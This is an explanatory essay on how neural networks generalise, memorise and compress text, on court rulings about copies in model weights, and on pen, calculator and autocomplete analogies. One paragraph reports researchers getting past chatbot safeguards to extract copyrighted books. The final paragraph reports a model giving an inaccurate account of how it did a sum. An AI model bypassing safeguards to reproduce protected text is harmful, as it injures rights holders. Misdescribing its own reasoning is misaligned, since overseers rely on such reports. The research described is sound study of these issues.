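Pa is the proportion of association units that a stimulus activates. Pc11 is the probability that a unit active for one member of class 1 is also active for another member of that class, and Pc12 is the probability that it is also active for a member of class 2. Unrelated stimuli would share units at about the rate Pa, so the condition means that members of the same class must share more units than unrelated stimuli do, and members of different classes must share fewer. In the example, Pa is 0.10, and the condition holds because 0.30 > 0.10 > 0.05.

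The role of Pa is easy to miss in the simplest machine, where it might seem enough for 30 to be larger than 5. It is clearer in another version, in which active units gain value at the expense of inactive ones and the total stays constant. In that version, a unit that fires at the average rate loses as much as it gains. After the same training, the active units on the correct side would be about 22 above their starting value and those on the other side about 6 below it. If the condition fails, the machine may do no better than chance or may tend to give the wrong response. The condition could fail if members of class 2 were so large that they activated most of the units that members of class 1 activate.

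Rosenblatt's result was mainly mathematical. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but left the details for a later publication. The limit that Pr and Pg share can be below 100%. It rises with the number of association units, and he calculated that a machine with several thousand of them should make almost no errors in telling squares from circles.

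Like Hebb, Rosenblatt kept the idea from the switchboard analogy that memory lies in the connections, but dropped the fixed lines. If an experimenter removes some of the association units, the machine gets slightly worse at everything it has learned rather than losing any single habit. This roughly matches Lashley's lesion results.

Rosenblatt also acknowledged that the machine generally could not follow an instruction that depends on a relation between two things, such as "Name the object left of the square". It could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right, but he thought that handling relations would take a system "more advanced in principle".

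### Comparing without looking anything up

We can also calculate the average of 30 in the example one training square at a time. Suppose the new square activates 200 of the units that feed "square". Each training square shares 60 of those units with it, so the 100 training squares contribute 6,000 in total, and 6,000 divided by 200 is 30. The machine's score is therefore a sum over its training examples, each weighted by how many units it shares with the new stimulus. The result is the same as if the machine had compared the new stimulus with a stored list of examples, although it keeps no such list.

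Mathematicians call a system that predicts in this way a kernel machine. It has the form

y = g(Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b)

where x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The number aᵢ sets how much training example i counts and in which direction, b is a constant, and g is an optional final step, such as turning a score into a yes or no. In the perceptron, K counts shared units.

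Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that modern neural networks also have this form. Engineers usually train them by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps. For any input x, one can ask how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of answers is called the gradient, written ∇y(x). Domingos defined the similarity of two inputs as

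K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and totals the result over the whole course of training. Two inputs are similar if the changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other. For a perceptron, raising a unit's value changes the summed score only if the unit is active, so the product again counts shared units.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it, which would make the lookup table a much better comparison than it seemed. But this conclusion goes further than his theorem. In an ordinary kernel machine, the numbers aᵢ are the same for every input, whereas in his formula, as he acknowledged, both aᵢ and b depend on the new input. His proof also assumes that the training steps are vanishingly small.

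*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) relaxes the second assumption by extending the result to the training methods that engineers use, including Adam, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. The proof still excludes networks with some common kinds of unit. The first problem is harder to remove. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found the changing aᵢ difficult to interpret and suggested a more careful reading, in which the network's *rate of change* at each moment of training has exactly the form of a kernel machine.

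Even if the formula were exact, a network could still answer correctly far from its training examples. Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at zero and returns wx. If its only training example is that 3 should give 6, gradient descent will bring w to 2. This model is a kernel machine with K(x, x′) = xx′. Its one stored example has the coefficient a = 2/3, so for an input of 1,000 it returns 2/3 × 1,000 × 3 = 2,000. This weighted sum over training examples is equivalent to the rule of doubling the input, so if the right answer is always twice the input, the model is correct even very far from the example it was trained on.

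Courtois and colleagues found both outcomes. They gave a network the outline of a shape and trained it to fill in the inside. One simple rule that solves the task is to scan each row from the left and switch between outside and inside at every boundary pixel. The network filled in shapes like those in its training data almost perfectly, but did badly on a more complicated one, where the overlap between the area it filled and the correct area was only 51% of the total area the two covered.

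They then tried a one-dimensional version with rows of 128 pixels, ten of them boundary pixels, and a network whose layout suited the rule. They trained it on 10,000 of about 10¹⁴ possible rows. When the layers were wide enough, it learned the correct rule, and its error on rows with 20 boundary pixels was about one in ten million. With narrower layers, it learned the rule only when they started it very close to the solution. A slight change to the layout also stopped it from learning the rule. A general formula that applies to anything trained by gradient descent cannot explain why these networks behaved so differently.

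### Networks that can memorise anything

An older explanation of generalisation was that a good model is too simple to memorise its training examples. If a model that can only represent simple patterns still gets those examples right, it has probably found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this explains the success of neural networks. They trained several networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, both with the true labels and with every label replaced by a random one, so that a frog might be labelled a truck.

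| Network | Training images, true labels | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. With random labels, the networks memorised essentially the whole training set and did no better than guessing on new images, much like Rosenblatt's machine in its random environment. In a larger test on ImageNet, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

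These networks can memorise, so simplicity does not explain their results. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network that could represent only simple patterns would have failed on the random labels during training. The usual precautions against memorising do not explain the results either. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception network on randomly cropped images and penalised large weights, it got 89.05% of new images right. Without either precaution, it still got 85.75%.

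The experiment shows that a neural network can act like a lookup table. It is sometimes taken as evidence that neural networks are lookup tables, but the same network, trained in the same way on true labels, got more than eight times as many new images right as guessing would. Even with random labels, a network may do more than memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then trained on new images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second and sometimes made it harder, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves.

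All three networks were perfect on the training images, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 30 percentage points. The training examples alone do not determine what a network should do with other inputs. That also depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions about the answer that a learner brings to the data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this bias as implicit in a network's architecture, and notes that the best architecture depends on the data and the task. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights all over an image, so what they learn about an ear in one corner also applies in another. The plain network has to learn about each corner separately.

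### A preference for simple answers

An architecture can make some answers impossible, or it can only make them less likely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias, and thinks that it explains how a network can both memorise noise and generalise from real data. His example is a curve of the form

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

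with a very large J, so that it can pass through almost any set of points. Training minimises the error plus a penalty, Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, which makes the higher powers of x more expensive.

Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through both, and so does the curve y = x⁵. If γ is 10, the penalty is 10 for the line and 100,000 for the curve, so training strongly favours the line. At x = 0.5 the line gives 0.5 and the curve gives about 0.03, so the penalty determines the model's output for an input that was not in its training data. The model could still fit data that followed a complicated curve, or were pure noise, but it would incur a larger penalty. Wilson argues that this polynomial behaves as strangely as Zhang's networks did. He also reproduced their results on partly random labels with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model.

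Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson's answer is that a network is simple if one can compress it into a small file, however many weights it has. A mathematical guarantee makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and P is the weight that one gives to the learned solution before seeing the data. A natural choice is to give a solution that takes C bits to write down a weight of 2^−C, so shorter descriptions count for more.

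Suppose a network labels all of its 50,000 training images correctly and can be compressed to 1,000 bits. With δ at 0.05, its expected error on new images is at most about 8%. If the labels were random, with ten categories, writing them down would take about 166,000 bits. The same formula then gives a limit of more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The formula therefore separates these two cases, which Zhang's experiment showed the older theory could not do. Real networks do not compress to 1,000 bits, but Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights.

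This seems a good answer to the puzzle of random labels, but it has limits. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. The adder that reads only two digits is easy to describe, so the formula would correctly predict success on new two-digit sums, but it would not reveal the adder's failure on longer ones. The guarantee also does not explain why training finds a compressible solution. Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient descent favours simple solutions, as it does in linear models. Wilson doubts that this is necessary. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and found that it generalised competitively. He thinks that simple solutions may vastly outnumber the others in large networks. He says it is still an open question why larger networks seem to favour simplicity more strongly.

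### Where similarity comes from

The perceptron and the kernel formula both explain generalisation by similarity, but neither explains what makes two things similar. Rosenblatt recognised this. He wrote that similarity depends on how the perceiving system is organised, rather than being a fixed property of shapes, and that this organisation develops through contact with a particular environment.

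The designer of Rosenblatt's machine chooses which stimuli it treats as alike, and so how it generalises. In the simple version, two stimuli are alike if they cover the same area of the retina, whatever their outlines. A white triangle on black and a black triangle on white light up opposite points, so this version would probably fail a test that Lashley's rats passed. Rosenblatt proposed adding a layer of units, each with connections clustered around one spot, to make the machine sensitive to contours. Raising the units' thresholds makes different stimuli activate fewer of the same units, so the machine treats fewer stimuli as alike.

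In modern networks, unlike the 1958 machine, training changes the weights in every layer, including those that determine which units an input activates, so it changes which inputs are similar. Rosenblatt was already studying machines with adjustable connections from the retina by 1962. Guo and colleagues tracked the kernel during training in some simple networks and found that it increasingly grouped inputs by class. They also note that leading networks do much better than versions whose kernel stays fixed. Domingos played this down, arguing that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture defined in advance. But those features depend on the current weights, and the weights depend on the data, so it seems fair to say that the network has partly learned its measure of similarity.

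The engineer's sums show how much a network's answer can depend on which sums it treats as similar. A network that treats sums as similar when they share most of their digits will place 37 + 48 close to 37 + 47 and may well answer 84. A network that treats sums as similar when they have the same total will place 37 + 48 with 40 + 45 and answer 85. Both networks would keep their memory in their connections and compare the new sum with old ones, but the second could only judge similarity by total if it had already learned most of what there is to know about adding.

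## Is a trained model a stored copy of its text?

Long before there were learning machines, people explained memory by comparing it to a writing surface. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks his companions to imagine a block of wax in the soul. We press what we see, hear or think into the wax, as a signet ring stamps a seal, and we remember it for as long as the mark lasts. Socrates adds that people with soft wax learn quickly but also forget quickly.

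Socrates used the wax tablet to explain how someone can mistake one thing for another. He has marks of both Theaetetus and Theodorus in his wax, and when he sees one of them in the distance, he may match the sight to the wrong mark, like a man who puts his shoes on the wrong feet. But then he thinks of people who add 5 and 7 and get 11. They aren't looking at anything, so they have no sight to match to the wrong mark, and Socrates gives up the wax as an explanation. The tablet also can't account for the adding itself, because it only stores numbers.

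In 1925 Sigmund Freud compared memory to the Mystic Writing-Pad, a small device then on sale, to explain how the mind can always take in something new and yet keep what it took in before. Ink on paper lasts but fills the page, while a slate has room again only after someone wipes it. The pad has a sheet of clear celluloid and a sheet of waxed paper over a slab of dark wax. A stylus makes the paper stick to the wax, which shows through as writing. Lifting the sheets clears the writing and makes room for more, but the grooves stay in the slab and can still be read in the right light. Freud admitted that the comparison fails in one respect, because the pad cannot bring back erased writing by itself, as a person's memory can.

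A network's weights resemble the slab because every training text leaves some trace in the same set of numbers. Rosenblatt thought that nobody could reconstruct the original images from such traces. *Memorization and Memory Devices in Early Machine Learning* (Dobson, 2023) notes that large language models cast doubt on this assumption, because researchers have recovered training examples from them. Researchers can now measure how much of the text survives in the weights.

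### The blurry JPEG

In 2013, workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The Xerox machine compressed each scanned page by storing a single copy of any regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. Because the wrong labels were sharp rather than blurred, the workers couldn't tell from the print quality that they were wrong.

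The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, uses the copier case to explain language models. The copier's compression was lossy, meaning it permanently discarded information, as the JPEG format does with photographs. Chiang asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet and want to save all its text on a server with 1% of the space it needs. They write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead of the words. Nobody can search the server for an exact quotation, but it can answer questions with the gist of what the web said. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this, except that the missing detail is hard to notice because the output is always grammatical.

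The analogy also explains why chatbots make things up. If a program has to rebuild text after discarding 99% of it, much of what it produces will be made up but look as plausible as the copier's room labels. Image software often fills in a lost pixel by averaging the pixels around it, a method called interpolation. In Chiang's view, ChatGPT does something similar when a user asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, because it generates text that lies between two known points.

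Chiang himself raised the best objection to his view, which is that a model that compresses the web well enough may have found the principles behind the text. Someone who wanted to compress a file of a million sums as far as possible, for example, would write a calculator program, which could then do any other sum as well. He answered with evidence from GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. It got sums with two-digit numbers right almost every time, but sums with five-digit numbers only 10% of the time, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry digits. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this is evidence about an early model rather than about language models in general.

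The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Chiang in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He granted that the claim is true in a sense, since GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are very small compared with the whole internet. But he objected that Chiang treated this as the essential fact about ChatGPT, and so saw it as a degraded search engine. Chiang had asked what use a blurry JPEG is when we still have the original, and Barak pointed out that ChatGPT already had 100 million users. That answers Chiang's question, but it is little evidence of how the system works, because people might find plenty of uses for a blurry copy.

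Chiang also said his analogy would stop applying if models began to write text good enough to train new models. Repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, so he expected companies to keep model-written text out of their training data. Microsoft's 2024 technical report on its Phi 4 model describes training data that consisted largely of model-written text. By Chiang's test, the analogy already fits badly in at least one case, although Microsoft selected and filtered that text, and resaving a JPEG involves no such step.

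### Prediction is compression

The link between language models and compression is more than an analogy. Suppose two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits, or binary digits, as possible. At each point in the text, both copies give the same probabilities for the next token. The sender therefore only has to transmit enough for the receiver to tell which token actually came next. With an ideal code, a token to which the model gave probability p costs

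−log₂ p bits

so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1/1024 costs 10. A token that the model thought almost certain costs almost nothing.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains arithmetic coding, a method that comes very close to this ideal. The sender starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the paper's example, the first token is the letter A, which has a probability of 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that stretch in the same way. The next letter, I, has a probability of 0.6 after A and gets the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 wide. At the end, the sender transmits a binary fraction that falls inside the last stretch. A narrower stretch takes more digits to specify.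 A width of 0.27 takes about 1.9 bits, 1.15 for the A and 0.74 for the I. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message.

This code length is the same as the training loss for next-token prediction, except that the loss usually uses natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is about 0.69. A lower training loss therefore means a shorter code, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

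The average length of the code can hide large differences between models, however. Barak reports on Windows on Theory that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97 per token and the version with 175 billion had 1.73. In bits, that is about 2.8 and 2.5, so the larger model shortened the code by only 12%. Yet its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers was 94.2%, against 9.2% for the smaller one. Subtraction problems make up a tiny share of the web, so learning to solve them hardly shortens a model's average code. This is Barak's better argument, because it shows that two models can be almost equally blurry by Chiang's standard and still differ greatly in what they can do.

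Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data other than text. They took Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, and used its predictions, without changing its weights, to compress small greyscale patches of photographs and short clips of recorded speech. This reduced the patches to 43.4% of their original size and the clips to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the clips to 30.3%.

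These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but its weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the compressed version with weights included was 14 times as large as the original. A much smaller network, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed the same text to 17.7% with its weights included, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. But the researchers had trained that network only on Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the photographs.

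The results for Chinchilla are hard to explain if the model is only a compressed copy of its training text. A JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress another photograph, let alone a voice. Chiang compared a language model to a compressed file, but Delétang and colleagues used one as a program that compresses files, and it worked on kinds of data that were rare in its training. It must have picked up regularities from the first part of each clip or patch and used them to predict the rest.

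### How much fits in the weights

To find out how much a model could be storing, researchers have to separate what it has stored from what it can work out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens, which leave nothing to work out. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it took to encode each sequence using the model. Any reduction below 704 bits had to come from information the model had stored.

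The networks stored small sets of random sequences completely. As the sets grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at a limit that depended on the network's size. One network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across all the networks, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each parameter occupied 16 bits in the computer, so most of that space did not store data. When the researchers used 32 bits per parameter instead, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

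The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from small GPT-2-type networks with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. It is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, which they obtained with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for a different family of networks that learned random labels. Because these other estimates are lower, it is safer to treat 3.6 as a high estimate than as a constant.

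Even a high estimate is enough to rule out a complete copy. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a network 400 times larger than any they used to measure it, then

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Even with GPT-3's predictions, the text would still take about 2.5 bits per token to store, so a complete copy would need more than a thousand times the space available. Chiang's imaginary server had proportionally more room, enough for 1% of the web.

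This supports his explanation of invented answers, at least for obscure facts. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A smaller model has to leave out many of those facts, but it can still produce a fluent sentence about any of them.

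But 0.002 bits per token is an average, and a model need not spread its storage evenly. A novel of 100,000 tokens, at 2.5 bits each, takes 250,000 bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model could hold more than 100,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Storing a few hundred books word for word would use less than 1% of its capacity. Training also favours storing repeated text, because storing a passage that appears on a thousand websites lowers the penalty a thousand times.

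### Books that come out whole

Researchers test for stored text by extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training data. Usually they give it 50 tokens from a book and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test throughout 200 books, using 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They calculated the probability that a model would produce each passage and counted the passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

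Most of the models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. It had memorised practically all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, but on average only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the researchers took their sample. The table gives the share of two books that is in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

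| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

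All three models had both books in their training data. Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. They supplied the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Two controls make it very hard to attribute the *Harry Potter* result to anything but storage. To check whether a good enough model could simply guess how a novel continues, the researchers ran the same test on books that came out in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came anywhere near the threshold. They also tried Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From one book tested in detail, it reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as lines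 from the King James Bible.

Nobody fully understands why a model stores one book and not another. Repetition is probably a large part of the reason, since the most memorised books were often popular ones, and several companies' models had memorised the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. When Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their training text and used enough data, their models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Training choices also matter. Researchers extracted 49.1% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% and 5.8% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

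The measured amount also depends on the method. The share of *Beloved* that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when they gave the model 800 tokens of the book at a time instead of 50. A low figure may therefore mean only that the cue was too short. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B reproduced 7.24% of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the likeliest next token. Counting every passage with a high enough probability raised this to 20.91%.

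Companies add safeguards to the chatbots they sell, but these do not always prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not those of the other two. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

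Chiang wrote of his compressed web that "you'll never get an exact match". That is true of most books but not all. A JPEG is usually about equally blurry all over, whereas Llama 3.1 70B retains much of the wording of *Harry Potter* and almost none of the wording of *Sandman Slim*.

### Whether the weights contain copies

Copyright law restricts copying, so courts have had to decide which description of a model is right. In the American lawsuits, according to Cooper and colleagues, authors call language models giant copy machines, and companies reply that the weights contain only statistical correlations.

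Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), which the High Court in London decided on 4 November, a photograph agency sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of its case, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an infringing article (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she rejected Getty's argument that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it. She found that the weights "have never contained or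 stored an infringing copy" and were purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *copyright infringement and ai insights from stability ai v getty*).

A court in Munich took the other view in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court ruled that both the lyrics a model outputs and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. They also cite the case as one in which simple prompts were enough to extract the text.

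The Munich decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026. In a High Court judgment of December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the London ruling. She said that no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and that reasonable lawyers might disagree.

The rulings concern different laws, kinds of model and evidence. Getty's central argument was about how Stability had made the model, and did not depend on extracting any particular photograph from it. GEMA's case was about particular lyrics that the model did reproduce. Each court's description is accurate for some works in some models, judging by the extraction evidence. Richard Kadrey sued Meta, but the Llama models had memorised almost none of his book *Sandman Slim*. J. K. Rowling would have had much better evidence of memorisation.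 Cooper and colleagues conclude that authors cannot easily bring such claims as a group, because the extent of memorisation varies between books and between models.

The answer matters a great deal to companies that let anyone download their models. If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download may distribute another copy. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and Cooper and colleagues note that a court could order a model destroyed.

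### What a JPEG cannot answer

Chiang's calculator example shows how a shortage of space can lead to generalisation, and the engineer's 5,000 sums illustrate this with numbers. Each answer lies between 0 and 198, so storing the answers separately takes about 7.6 bits each, or 38,000 bits in all. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 2,000 parameters can hold only 7,200 bits. If it still gets all 5,000 sums right, it must have found some regularity that covers many of them, and the same regularity may well give the right answer to 37 + 48.

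Morris and colleagues saw signs of this in models trained on real text. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the training data approached the limit of what the model could store, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded that limit. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them. This cannot fully explain generalisation, because Zhang and colleagues' image networks had room to memorise every label, even random ones, and still generalised when the labels were true.

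A JPEG doesn't generalise, however small the file, because it shows the same picture every time it is opened. A language model takes an input, and most of the inputs people give it are new. Chiang explains how it handles them as interpolation, which, unlike a stored picture, does make predictions about new inputs. A system that averages nearby training examples can use 37 + 47 = 84 and 37 + 49 = 86 to get the correct answer, 85, for 37 + 48. If it was trained only on two-digit sums, it can't do the same for 412 + 359, because all its examples use smaller numbers, so it has none on the other side to average. If a network with that training reliably returns the correct answer, 771, interpolation cannot be the explanation.

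## Is a language model a tool for writing, like a pen, a calculator or autocomplete?

Many people compare a language model to a tool because they use it to get something done. A writer who compares ChatGPT to a pen or a typewriter usually means that the text and any mistakes in it are still hers. People who call a language model a calculator for words tend to mean that it takes over routine work and that nobody needs to fear it. Critics who call it autocomplete mean that it only continues text, so its fluency shouldn't impress anyone.

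Taken literally, the three comparisons make different predictions.

| Comparison | Errors | Initiative | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen or typewriter | All come from the writer | None | Anything the writer can do |
| Calculator | None, if the user presses the right keys | None | Any problem of the kind it was built for, and no others |
| Autocomplete | Text that sounds likely but may be false | None, and it looks no further than the next word | Good where the text resembles its training data, poor elsewhere |

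### The pen

A pen adds no content, so if a handwritten letter gets the law wrong, the writer made the mistake. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, in ten words, to complain to a railway company about a late train. The chatbot writes a 300-word letter citing a rule that would entitle her to a full refund but does not exist. She had never heard of the rule, so the mistake came from the chatbot, and if she thinks of the chatbot as a pen, she has no reason to look for it. The comparison would fit much better if she had written the letter herself and only asked for help with the spelling.

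Unlike a pen, a model can also contribute more than its user, and can do better without one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the model each assessed the case separately before the model combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

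A person can still be the author of work that a model generated, but for different reasons than if they had used a pen. For one exhibition, Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with the image generator DALL·E and chose about 20 to show. He drew none of them, yet it seems natural to call the exhibition his, because he wrote and revised the prompts and rejected nearly all the results. His role was more like that of a photographer choosing from a year's worth of negatives than that of someone using a pen.

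The pen comparison is more convincing as a claim about who is responsible for the text. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed citations to court decisions that a chatbot had made up. A lawyer has to check what she files, whether it came from a chatbot, a trainee or her own memory. This duty does not depend on how the software works, but it is worth stating because chatbots, unlike pens, can make up cases.

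### A calculator for words

The software developer Simon Willison used the phrase "calculator for words" to stop people from treating chatbots as search engines. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (Willison, 2023), he agreed with Chiang that a model cannot hold every fact in its training data, and advised people to paste the facts they need into the prompt for the model to work on. The model could then summarise an essay, pull the main facts out of an article or rewrite a paragraph in the voice of a pirate.

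Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the same phrase for another purpose. The Star's *Homework will ‘never be the same’ says ChatGPT founder* (2023) reports that he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", and that teaching and assessment would have to change. The Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he repeated the comparison at Harvard, where he recalled that people had once wanted to ban calculators from schools too, which he thought was an overreaction.

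Willison uses the comparison to warn about facts, and Altman uses it to reassure people about schools. Altman's argument is about how schools adapt to a new device, so it could be right even if a language model works nothing like a calculator. But it depends on what the device does for the student. A calculator does one step of a maths problem and the student still decides which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can produce the whole essay, including the choice of what to argue. Teachers can also count on a calculator to be right, which they can't do with a chatbot.

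Willison conceded one flaw in the comparison, which Andy Baio had pointed out. A calculator gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model usually words its reply differently on each run. A developer can remove most of this variation by having the software always choose the most likely token, but the model could still give the same wrong answer each time.

A calculator is reliable because engineers built it to follow a known procedure that gives the right answer. Nobody has written down such a procedure for summarising an essay, and there is no single right summary. Willison recommended using language models with the facts supplied, but he had already caught the search chatbots Bing and Bard adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

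Even when a language model does a sum, it does not work like a calculator. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This second network had 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a sum that ends in 5. They then checked their findings by changing the activity inside the original model.

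For 36 + 59, the researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5, a fact the model had memorised much as children memorise their tables. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the two calculations they had found.

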